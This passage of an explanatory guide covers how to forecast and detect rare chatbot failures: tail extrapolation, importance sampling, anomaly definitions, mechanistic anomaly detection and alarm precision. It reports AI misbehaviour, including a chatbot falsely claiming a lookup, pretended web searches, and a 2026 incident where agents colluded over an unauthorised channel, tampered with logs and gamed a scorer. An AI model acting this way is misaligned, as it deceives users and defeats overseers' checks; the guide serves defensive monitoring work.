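where *C* = e^(*b*/*a*). Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a test of 1,000 requests, these run from about the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level.

For example, suppose −ln *Q* is 20 at 100 requests and 10 at 1,000. It has halved while the number of requests grew tenfold, and under a power law it will halve again with every further factor of ten:

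| Requests | −ln *Q* | Chance of failure for the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failure, yet a deployment 100 times larger is forecast to include a request that fails about one time in twelve. This forecast depends on the measured values, so if −ln *Q* at 1,000 requests had been 9 or 11, the forecast for 100,000 would have been 16% or 4% respectively.

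The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives the straight line, so they call this the Gumbel-tail method. They chose Gumbel by loose analogy with the scaling laws for pretraining loss, so the main support for the method has to come from its results.

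Knowing the worst request is not always enough. If each request gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure among *n* requests is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

where *p_i* is the elicitation probability of request *i*. With 100,000 requests at 1 in 100,000 each, this is 63%, although no single request is at all risky. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, by drawing elicitation probabilities at random from the measured values and the extrapolated tail.

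### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers used a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 of these requests. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. To save computation, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the models' token probabilities instead of sampling replies.

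The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline, a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors seldom made a negligible risk look large or a large one look negligible, but a developer could not have known beforehand which forecasts would be far off.

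The gap between the methods was larger for forecasts of how many requests exceed a given danger level. The researchers used the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence and made forecasts only for levels that fewer than one request in the whole test set was expected to reach. The Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of about 6 on average and the log-normal method by a factor of about 4,500.

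The method also worked in a smaller experiment with real sampled replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 requests 100 to 500 times, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained the key word. The average error was a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest value in the test set would remain the highest. The experiment covered only probabilities large enough to show up in a few hundred samples, and no deployment set had more than 10,000 requests.

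In another experiment, the researchers used 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants, such as a legal adviser, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the worse of two options in questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The forecasts were again close, though a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

### Sampling from an altered copy

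The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20% by repeated sampling takes around a million replies to a single request. Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by tracking one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same information in many other words.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They sample replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If *x_1* to *x_k* are replies from the altered copy to a request *c*, the estimate of the original model's elicitation probability is

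(1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] × h(x_i)

where *p* is the probability that the original model gives to a reply, *q* is the probability that the altered copy gives to it, and *h* is 1 if the grader flags the reply and 0 if not. The ratio *p*/*q* is the reply's weight. It is small for replies that the altered copy gives too often.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the altered copy gives one half the time. Among 500 replies from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

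The researchers make the altered copy by steering, which means shifting the model's internal state while it writes. The shift must be large enough to produce more than a few harmful replies, but if it is too large, the copy writes replies that the original model would hardly ever write, and the estimate then depends on a few replies with large weights. They therefore blend the altered copy with the original and choose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

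The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to harmless questions, and it saved the most replies where the behaviour was rarest.

Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and they left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply. The comparison therefore doesn't test estimates for behaviours much rarer than 1 in 10,000. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to verify by sampling. In theory the method is correct on average, but if the original model has a way of misbehaving that the altered copy almost never shows, a few hundred replies will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

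The method also requires the model's weights. A company that uses a hosted service would have to rely on repeated sampling or ask the provider to run the test.

### How rewording changes rare probabilities

Paraphrasing a question can greatly change the probability of a rare answer, even though earlier tests found that it usually has little effect on a model's average accuracy. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful reply. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

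Even if the other 24 wordings were completely safe, the average over all 25 would be 0.8%, about 8,000 times the figure for the original. A test that used only the original would have missed nearly all the risk.

Some of this contrast comes from picking the highest of 25 estimates, so the researchers checked it with ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. Phi-4 did so for 5% and 31%. The effect is therefore real, although a few of the rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly.

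The formula that turns scores into probabilities helps explain why rare answers are so sensitive to wording. Adding δ to the score of an unlikely token multiplies its probability by about e^δ. If a new wording adds 5 to the score of a token that begins a harmful reply, a probability of 1 in a million becomes 1 in 7,000. The same increase takes a token from 99% to 99.99%, a change too small for any accuracy test to detect.

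The researchers also used their estimates to predict the worst case among requests they had not tested. If *F*(τ) is the share of tested requests with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% for measurement and 70% to stand in for deployment, and found the formula's predictions reliable. But each request had 25 wordings, so nearly every request appeared in both groups. The test therefore shows that the formula can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the effect of new requests. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any level above the highest tested value, whereas the Gumbel-tail method can extrapolate beyond it.

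### Searching in stages

Importance sampling can also search for rare requests instead of rare replies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used it to estimate the probability that a random input makes a small model produce a particular token. Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that when this probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, such searches often find no triggering input and estimate it as zero.

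Testers can also estimate a rare event's probability in stages. Suppose a tester wants to know how often random prompts make a model write more than 10,000 tokens. The tester runs 100 prompts and keeps the ten with the longest replies. The tester then makes small changes to those ten until there are 100 prompts again, all with replies at least as long as the shortest reply among the ten, and repeats the selection. If three rounds each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the final prompts pass 10,000 tokens, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. This method uses a few hundred prompts and the changes made to them, while direct sampling would need tens of thousands of prompts.

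*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study very long and very repetitive replies in ten open models, and very long ones in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The approach needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals, but it works only for behaviour that comes in degrees, such as length. The prompts were strings of tokens generated by a mathematical procedure, and changing the procedure changed the probabilities considerably. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

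Parulekar and Liu applied a similar staged search to the internal states of small models. Their method was usually more accurate than the best existing one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. A company worried about leaked addresses might reasonably prefer the older method, even if that means sometimes investigating a negligible risk.

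### Where the assumptions fail

The extreme-value forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, that users do not adapt to the model, that the tail continues in a straight line, and that the grader is reliable. For a public chatbot, the first two assumptions are the least likely to hold.

Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt. A user can resend a request, and if its elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once. The user can also try new wordings and keep the ones that come closest to working. The forecast treats requests as independent draws, so it does not cover someone who is deliberately searching for the worst one. It is better suited to accidental failures, such as a model leaking an address to a customer who never asked for it.

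Even without such users, the test set may lack a rare kind of request that will occur in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million requests and usually makes a model misbehave. A test of a million requests would probably not include it, while a deployment of ten billion would include it about a hundred times. They also prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference, yet have worst cases arbitrarily far apart. The tails may therefore differ even when a coverage table closely matches live traffic.

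They then tried the Gumbel-tail method on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size.

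These results look much worse than those of Jones and colleagues, but the two experiments differ. Schwarzer and Niekum based each forecast on only 44 prompts and reported results for the deployment size at which each model did worst. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 requests, all written by one model from one set of instructions, so the requests were probably more alike than real users' messages. The delivery company's traffic is closer to real users' messages, so the company should treat the 72% success rate as optimistic.

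A larger test set does not always solve the problem. In a related analysis of one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest score among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. The tail was evidently not straight. It may steepen where a new kind of prompt appears and flatten where scores approach a ceiling, and the ten highest test scores may not show either change.

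Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail is straight enough for the forecast to work. On the toxic prompts, a cautious version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which still answered ordinary questions normally. An earlier version also improved the forecasts, but the resulting models replied mostly with asterisks.

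The grader's reliability is easier to check, at least for false alarms, because staff can read the few replies it flags. They need to take particular care with importance sampling. An ordinary refusal may be twice as likely from the original model as from the altered copy, which gives it a weight of 2. If the grader wrongly flags one such refusal among 500 replies, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, 40 times the true value in the earlier example. Missed cases are harder to find, and if the grader scores every reply too low, an extrapolation from those scores will usually be too low as well.

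The company can test the straight-line assumption on its own logs. It could measure elicitation probabilities for 5,000 past requests, fit the line to a random 500, forecast the highest value among the other 4,500, and repeat this with many splits. If the forecasts are regularly too low, it should not extrapolate further. If they are accurate, the method works for forecasts covering up to about 5,000 requests of the same kind. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the traffic would probably be missing from every split.

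## Deciding what counts as anomalous

Before a company can call a chatbot's reply anomalous, it has to choose what to compare the reply with, because replies have no set normal range as boiler temperatures do. Different choices lead to different conclusions about the same reply.

Suppose the delivery company's instructions require its chatbot to look up a parcel in the tracking system before giving a date. A customer asks when a parcel will come, and the chatbot replies, "I've checked the tracking system, and your parcel will arrive on Monday." The log shows that it never looked anything up. The parcel does arrive on Monday. Whether the reply was an anomaly depends on which of five working definitions the company uses:

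| Definition | Best case | Test | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically rare | Short outputs that recur, such as refund amounts | Count how often similar outputs occurred before | Almost every long reply is unique |
| Contrary to a written specification | Behaviour that somebody foresaw and can describe | Check the reply and the logs against each rule | Rules have gaps, and some are vague |
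| Different from a reference model or period | Updates and technical faults | Give both versions the same requests | Faults that both versions share look normal |
| Produced by an unusual internal mechanism | Right answers reached in the wrong way | Compare the model's internal state with its state on trusted examples | Detectors work on some tasks and fail on others |
| Harmful | Leaked addresses, wrong refunds | Find out what happened to the customer | Harm may come to light late or depend on luck |

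The reply about Monday is not rare, since the chatbot sends thousands of sentences like it. It violates the specification, which requires a lookup. If last month's version made the same false claim in 1 conversation in 200 and this month's version does too, the reply does not differ from the reference. The mechanism is unusual because the chatbot guessed "Monday" instead of taking it from the tracking data, as it normally does. Nobody was harmed. The reply is therefore anomalous under two of the five definitions. If the parcel had arrived on Tuesday, after the customer had stayed at home all Monday, the same reply would also have been harmful.

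A written specification is the easiest definition to defend, because staff can point to the rule that the chatbot broke. But it covers only what its writers foresaw, and broad criteria can fill only some of the gaps. METR (2026) rates incidents on scales of overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence). An act that nobody had imagined can still score highly on both, but raters have to judge what the user intended and what the agent knew.

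Comparing two versions requires only the saved requests described earlier, not a set of rules. However, an update that corrects an old mistake also counts as a departure, and a fault that the reference version already has counts as normal. For example, if GPT-5.1 were the reference, calculator hacking in its successor would count as an anomaly only if it had become more or less common.

The company cares most about harm, but it loses evidence if it waits for harm to occur. If the chatbot's guessed dates are right 80% of the time, four out of five false claims do no visible damage. If the company counts only the harmful ones, it will think the problem is a fifth of its real size.

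### Why rarity fails for long replies

Rarity works well as a test for anomalous refunds. If nearly all of last year's refunds were under £50, one of £4,000 is worth checking. But nearly every long reply from a generative model is unique, so a rule that flagged any reply with a probability below one in a billion would flag almost all of them.

The company could divide each reply's surprisal by its length, so that long and short replies are comparable, and flag replies with a high average. This assumes that more probable text is more normal, which is not always true. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody flips it 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every flip, but anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would be astonished.

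| Result | Number of sequences | Probability of each | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 heads | 1 | 1.4 × 10^−222 | 1.4 × 10^−222 |
| Exactly 600 heads | 5 × 10^290 | 5 × 10^−293 | 2.6% |

If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 1,000 times, each sequence with 600 heads is about 10^70 times less likely than all heads, but there are so many of these sequences that one comes up fairly often. About 95% of the time, the number of heads will be between 570 and 630.

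Information theorists describe such results with the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the long-run average:

|−(1/n) ln p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Here *p(x)* is the probability of a sequence of *n* flips, ε is a small tolerance, and *H* is the entropy, the coin's long-run average surprisal. For this coin *H* is 0.673. With ε at 0.0125, the typical set contains the sequences with 570 to 630 heads. The all-heads sequence has an average surprisal of 0.511, which is too far below *H* to be in the set.

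A reply stuck in a loop is a chatbot's equivalent of all heads. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a language model often assigns a high probability to another repetition, so the loop has very low average surprisal. An alarm triggered only by high surprisal would miss it, even though any customer would notice.

### Unfamiliar data can look more probable

The same thing happens with real data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image generator called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. Its average surprisal was 3.46 bits per colour value on new CIFAR-10 photos but only 2.39 on photos of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which makes a typical house number around 2^3300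 times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photo.

A model trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a lower surprisal than new pictures of clothing (1.83 against 2.96). Two other kinds of image generator did the same. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photos a higher likelihood than house numbers, so the effect did not run in both directions.

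According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the effect is particularly likely when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* attributes the effect in models like Glow to their learning how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in all pictures, and little about what a picture shows. The pixels in a smooth house number are easier to predict from their neighbours than those in a picture of a frog in grass. Text also varies in predictability. In one case, C++ code proved much more predictable than news.

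Typicality offers a possible remedy, which is to flag data whose surprisal is too low as well as data whose surprisal is too high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for batches of *M* images:

|(1/M) Σ_m −ln p(x_m) − H| > ε

They estimated *H* from the training images and set ε at the value that 99% of random batches of familiar images stayed below. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, but only 1% of familiar batches. With another type of model trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged just 1% of batches of printed letters, even with 25 images in each, because the letters had almost the same surprisal as the clothes.

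Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the real problem is inaccurate models. The true CIFAR-10 distribution contains no house numbers, they say, so a perfect model would give them a likelihood of zero. They also show that the inaccuracy can be very small. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 100 foreign ones that should be impossible. If a model wrongly divides 0.01% of the total probability equally among the foreign images, each becomes slightly more likely than any familiar image. The model's average surprisal on familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, and it generates a foreign image about once in 10,000 attempts, so the error would be hard to notice from its test score or its output.

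### What a perfect model would not settle

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a model with no errors would leave the question open. For a continuous quantity, a model gives a probability density, and the density changes with the way somebody chooses to describe the data. If *f* converts a quantity *x* to a new scale, the density on that scale is

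p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where *f*′ is the rate at which the new scale changes with the old one. Suppose the company records how long its chatbot takes to reply, and the density is 0.1 per second at 2 seconds and 0.05 per second at 10 seconds. A 10-second reply looks like the odder of the two. If an engineer plots the logarithm of the time instead, which is common for such data, each density is multiplied by the time, giving 0.2 at 2 seconds and 0.5 at 10 seconds. Now the 2-second reply looks odder, although the replies are the same.

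Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of scale can produce any ranking of the data. It can also make every point equally likely, so that neither a low-density test nor a typicality test can identify any point as anomalous. They conclude that anyone who picks a scale is making assumptions about what is anomalous, usually without stating them.

Their proof does not apply directly to text, because tokens have probabilities rather than densities, and relabelling tokens does not change their probabilities. But they point out that a similar problem arises when texts are grouped into categories. Suppose the delivery chatbot gives Monday as the date in 90% of its replies, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and Friday in the other 10%, always in the same words. The Friday reply is then the most common text, at 10% compared with 0.9% for each Monday wording, even though Friday is the less common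 date. So the company has to decide which replies count as the same before it can call any of them rare.

Zhang and colleagues object that an impossible item stays impossible whatever the scale, so a perfect model would still detect it. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real anomalies are impossible, since even slight random noise in the pixels would give every image some likelihood. Their doubt seems justified for language models. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so no reply is impossible unless the software discards the least likely tokens.

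When the company scores replies with the chatbot's own probabilities, it has a perfect model of those replies, because the software draws them from the same probabilities. An error the chatbot makes often, such as inventing a date in every other conversation, therefore counts as typical. High surprisal may indicate an unlucky draw or a fault in the sampling software, but to notice a regular failing the company needs probabilities from another source, such as an earlier version of the model.

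### An anomaly compared with what?

Typicality does not fully explain why 1,000 heads would be astonishing. Zhang and colleagues use a similar coin to show that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Replacing one sequence with 600 heads in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so neither size nor probability is a reason to prefer the original.

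A better explanation is that people have an alternative in mind, namely a coin with two heads. If one coin in a million has two heads, then after 1,000 heads the odds are about 10^216 to 1 that this is such a coin. An ordinary-looking sequence with 600 heads would be just as astonishing if somebody had written it down in advance. Bayes' rule makes the comparison explicit:

odds of the alternative after seeing x = [p(x | alternative) / p(x | normal)] × odds before

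The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The tests described so far use only its denominator.

Any such test will miss some anomalies. A broken machine could produce the right number of heads, with the right variation from run to run, but always put the heads first. Its sequences would have exactly the same spread of surprisal as a genuine coin's, so a test based on surprisal would do no better than guessing, even though the pattern is obvious. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for practically any score a test might use, there are alternatives against which it does no better than chance. A tester therefore has to state which departures matter.

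*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and gives an example in which a bad model detects foreign data better than a perfect one. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although foreign values are hardly ever near −2. A bad model that places the familiar data far to the left gives lower likelihood to values further right, which is where foreign values tend to be. Given one familiar and one foreign value, the bad model ranks them correctly 92% of the time and the perfect model 86%. This measure is the AUROC, usually written as a fraction, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

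Li and colleagues mostly study classifiers, which many systems use to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Li and colleagues argue that neither measure shows whether the input came from a different source. For example, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and a distance-based detector built on it had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models made such errors less common, but the improvement was slow and some errors remained.

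Li and colleagues found the same with text. The language model BART had learned to judge, with 96.3% accuracy, whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers set an uncertainty threshold that passed 95% of familiar sentence pairs. It also passed more than 92% of the pairs from each of two other collections, so it was hardly better than guessing at telling unfamiliar pairs from familiar ones. But one of those collections uses the same task as the training data, so BART may have judged its pairs well. The researchers themselves say that users often want a model to cope with new data rather than flag it.

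Some poor results are simply due to benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that mistakenly counted one of the classifier's training categories as foreign. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The conceptual problem remained, since a detector trained only on familiar data still did worse than one trained on both familiar and foreign data.

Likelihood ratios avoid several of these difficulties. They don't change with the scale, and Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends them as a principled method rather than a patch for bad models. But they require an alternative model for comparison, which someone has to choose. The delivery company could use last month's chatbot, or a copy trained to invent tracking results. A ratio based on that copy may be useless for finding leaked addresses.

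### Single replies, contexts and groups

The definitions also need to specify what can be anomalous. *Anomaly Detection*, a 2009 survey by Varun Chandola, Arindam Banerjee and Vipin Kumar, distinguishes three types. A point anomaly stands out by itself, such as a promise that a parcel will arrive in 1947. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its circumstances, such as the reply "Your parcel will arrive on Sunday" to a customer in a village without Sunday deliveries. A collective anomaly is a group of items that are unremarkable individually but odd together, such as forty refunds of £49 to the same bank account when refunds of £50 need approval.

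Detecting each type requires different records. The text of the reply is enough to find the parcel from 1947. To catch the Sunday promise, the company also needs the customer's address and the delivery schedule. It will find the forty refunds only if it links conversations by bank account, because a monitor that reads each conversation separately will pass all of them.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, included a collective anomaly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over a week, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unauthorised shared channel and worked together for days on ways to make an automatic scorer accept their cheating.

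Some of what the agents did, such as trying to tamper with logs, would be anomalous even for a single agent. But one agent leaving a note in a file may just be keeping track of its work. It is anomalous for hundreds of supposedly isolated agents to read each other's notes, and someone can see this only by comparing their activity.

### Looking for an unusual reason

Looking inside the model might catch the false claim about Monday even if the text were flawless and the company had no log. In November 2022, Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a way to do this called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. When a robber replaces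 it with a perfect fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason.

Let *f(x)* be a number that describes the model's output for the input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will be visible. Over a set of trusted inputs, *f* varies around an average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x\**, the proposal is to determine how much of the difference *f(x\*)* − E[*f*] comes from the causes that explain the variation among the trusted inputs. If other causes contribute, the output is anomalous, even if the input is ordinary. A strange input does not make the output anomalous if the model handles it in the usual way.

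ARC hoped that the method could detect a model that behaves well in training only so that it will be deployed. Such a model's later misbehaviour would have a different internal cause, even if it looked harmless. But when Christiano wrote, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody could find explanations for large models' behaviour.

Experiments have therefore used simpler substitutes. In December 2023 the research group EleutherAI published a set of "quirky" language models. If a question began with "Alice:", the models answered as accurately as they could. If it began with "Bob:", they used an unreliable rule of thumb, which sometimes gave the right answer anyway. A detector had to identify which method a model was using without having seen any examples that began with "Bob:".

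Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder. A detector could have succeeded on the original version merely by noticing that the name was not Alice, so they used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with different names. One of their main detectors recorded the model's internal state *h* on the trusted questions, calculated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ (which describes how the components of the state vary together), and scored each new state by its squared distance from the mean:

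d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to shifts in directions in which the data usually vary little. Johnston and colleagues tried many other detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC for three of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
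| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic with the best detector, but close to chance on several other tasks. Some of Llama's low scores are uninformative because the model never properly learned to treat the two characters differently on three tasks. It did learn this on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection still mostly failed there. The population task was accidentally flawed because the right answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and never for the hard ones, so even normal test questions looked unfamiliar. The best scores also overstate performance, because the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the answers.

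On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC for Mistral was 0.828, slightly higher than the 0.790 on questions where they would disagree. It could therefore often detect the wrong method even when the answer was right, as in the lucky Monday reply. But it may have been responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than to the rule of thumb. Adding more names made detection worse, or no better, on every task but one, which suggests that detection had relied heavily on the names.

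Combining detectors did not help much. Scores from detectors that used the model's internal states had correlations of up to 0.99, so the detectors mostly failed on the same tasks. Another EleutherAI report, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, found that methods designed to trace a model's mechanisms did not consistently beat ones that used only its internal states. Judging examples in batches worked better than judging them one at a time, as it had with the typicality test.

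*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses another measure, influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same model parameters. It still defines normal behaviour by a trusted set. If the company's trusted conversations include some in which the chatbot guessed the date, guessing counts as a normal mechanism and no detector of this kind will flag it. The company also needs access to the model's internals, which hosted services seldom provide. For now, a log of tool calls is a far more reliable way to catch a chatbot's false claim that it checked the date.

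### Writing a usable definition

Since the five definitions disagree, the company should not ask its staff or its software to look for "anomalies" in general. It should write a separate definition for each departure that it cares about, with four parts. The reference is whatever the company compares the chatbot with. The unit is the thing that can be anomalous, such as a reply or a day's conversations. The threshold is how large the departure must be, and the owner is the person who decides unclear cases and what to do next. The delivery company might begin with three:

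| | False claim of a lookup | Too many handovers to staff | Leaked address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The current written instructions | The same chatbot over four normal weeks, when it handed over 10% of conversations | The company's privacy rules |
| Unit | One reply and its tool log | One day's conversations, about 400 | One reply and the customer's account |
| Threshold | One case | More than 14.5% | One case |
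| Owner | Lead engineer | Customer service manager | Privacy officer |

The 14.5% threshold is three standard errors above the usual rate of 10%, since the standard error for 400 conversations is 1.5 percentage points. If conversations were independent and nothing had changed, the rate would cross this threshold by chance less than once a year. But conversations are not always independent. A snowstorm can delay a thousand parcels on the same day, and the chatbot may then hand over 20% of conversations while working correctly. That rate still departs from the reference, and the owner has to find out whether the chatbot or the weather caused it.

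The wording should refer to facts that two people could check and agree on. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested how three small language models commented on the same failed checksum (a number used to detect changes in data). In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 called the event unusual in two of three replies and hedged in the third. Qwen3 described the mismatch but called it normal in two of three, and Mistral hedged every time. When the researchers told the models beforehand that a failure had just occurred, all three called it unusual every time. Nine replies per version is a tiny sample, but the results give the company a good reason to ask a grader "Does the log contain a lookup before this claim?" rather than "Is this reply anomalous?", and to avoid hinting at the answer.

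Thresholds and references go out of date. If the company starts allowing its chatbot to estimate dates when the tracking system is down, some replies that used to break the rules will become acceptable. The owner should date every version of a definition and, as with a changed judge model, apply the new version to some old conversations before comparing counts.

The owner also needs a way to handle cases that fit none of the definitions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate what caused the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. A delivery company can do the same on a smaller scale by giving staff one place to record any reply that bothers them, whether or not it breaks a rule. If similar entries keep appearing, the owner can turn them into a new definition and search old conversations for cases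 that everyone missed.

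## Building alarms that human operators can act on

Once the company has written definitions, it can have software check every conversation against them and alert staff to possible cases. The alerts' usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, the share of conversations that contain the behaviour. If the behaviour is rare, most alerts will be false even when the detector is accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

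Calculator hacking, the pretended web search described earlier, occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. Suppose a detector checks one reply in each of a million conversations for a behaviour this common, and that it catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag about 334 of the 352 real cases and about 10,000 of the 999,648 harmless conversations, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real.

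This share is the alarm precision. If π is the base rate, *r* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Catching every real case would raise the precision only from 3.2% to 3.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless conversations to about 1 in 3,000.

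An alarm with 3% precision can still be worth checking. If each check takes £3 of somebody's time, finding a real case costs about £93, which is worth paying to find a leaked address but not a clumsy apology. The delivery company's chatbot has about 400 conversations a day, so this detector would raise four false alarms a day and a real one about once a week. One person could check them in 20 minutes a day, but would see about 30 false alarms for every real one and might stop reading them carefully.

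### Adding a second check

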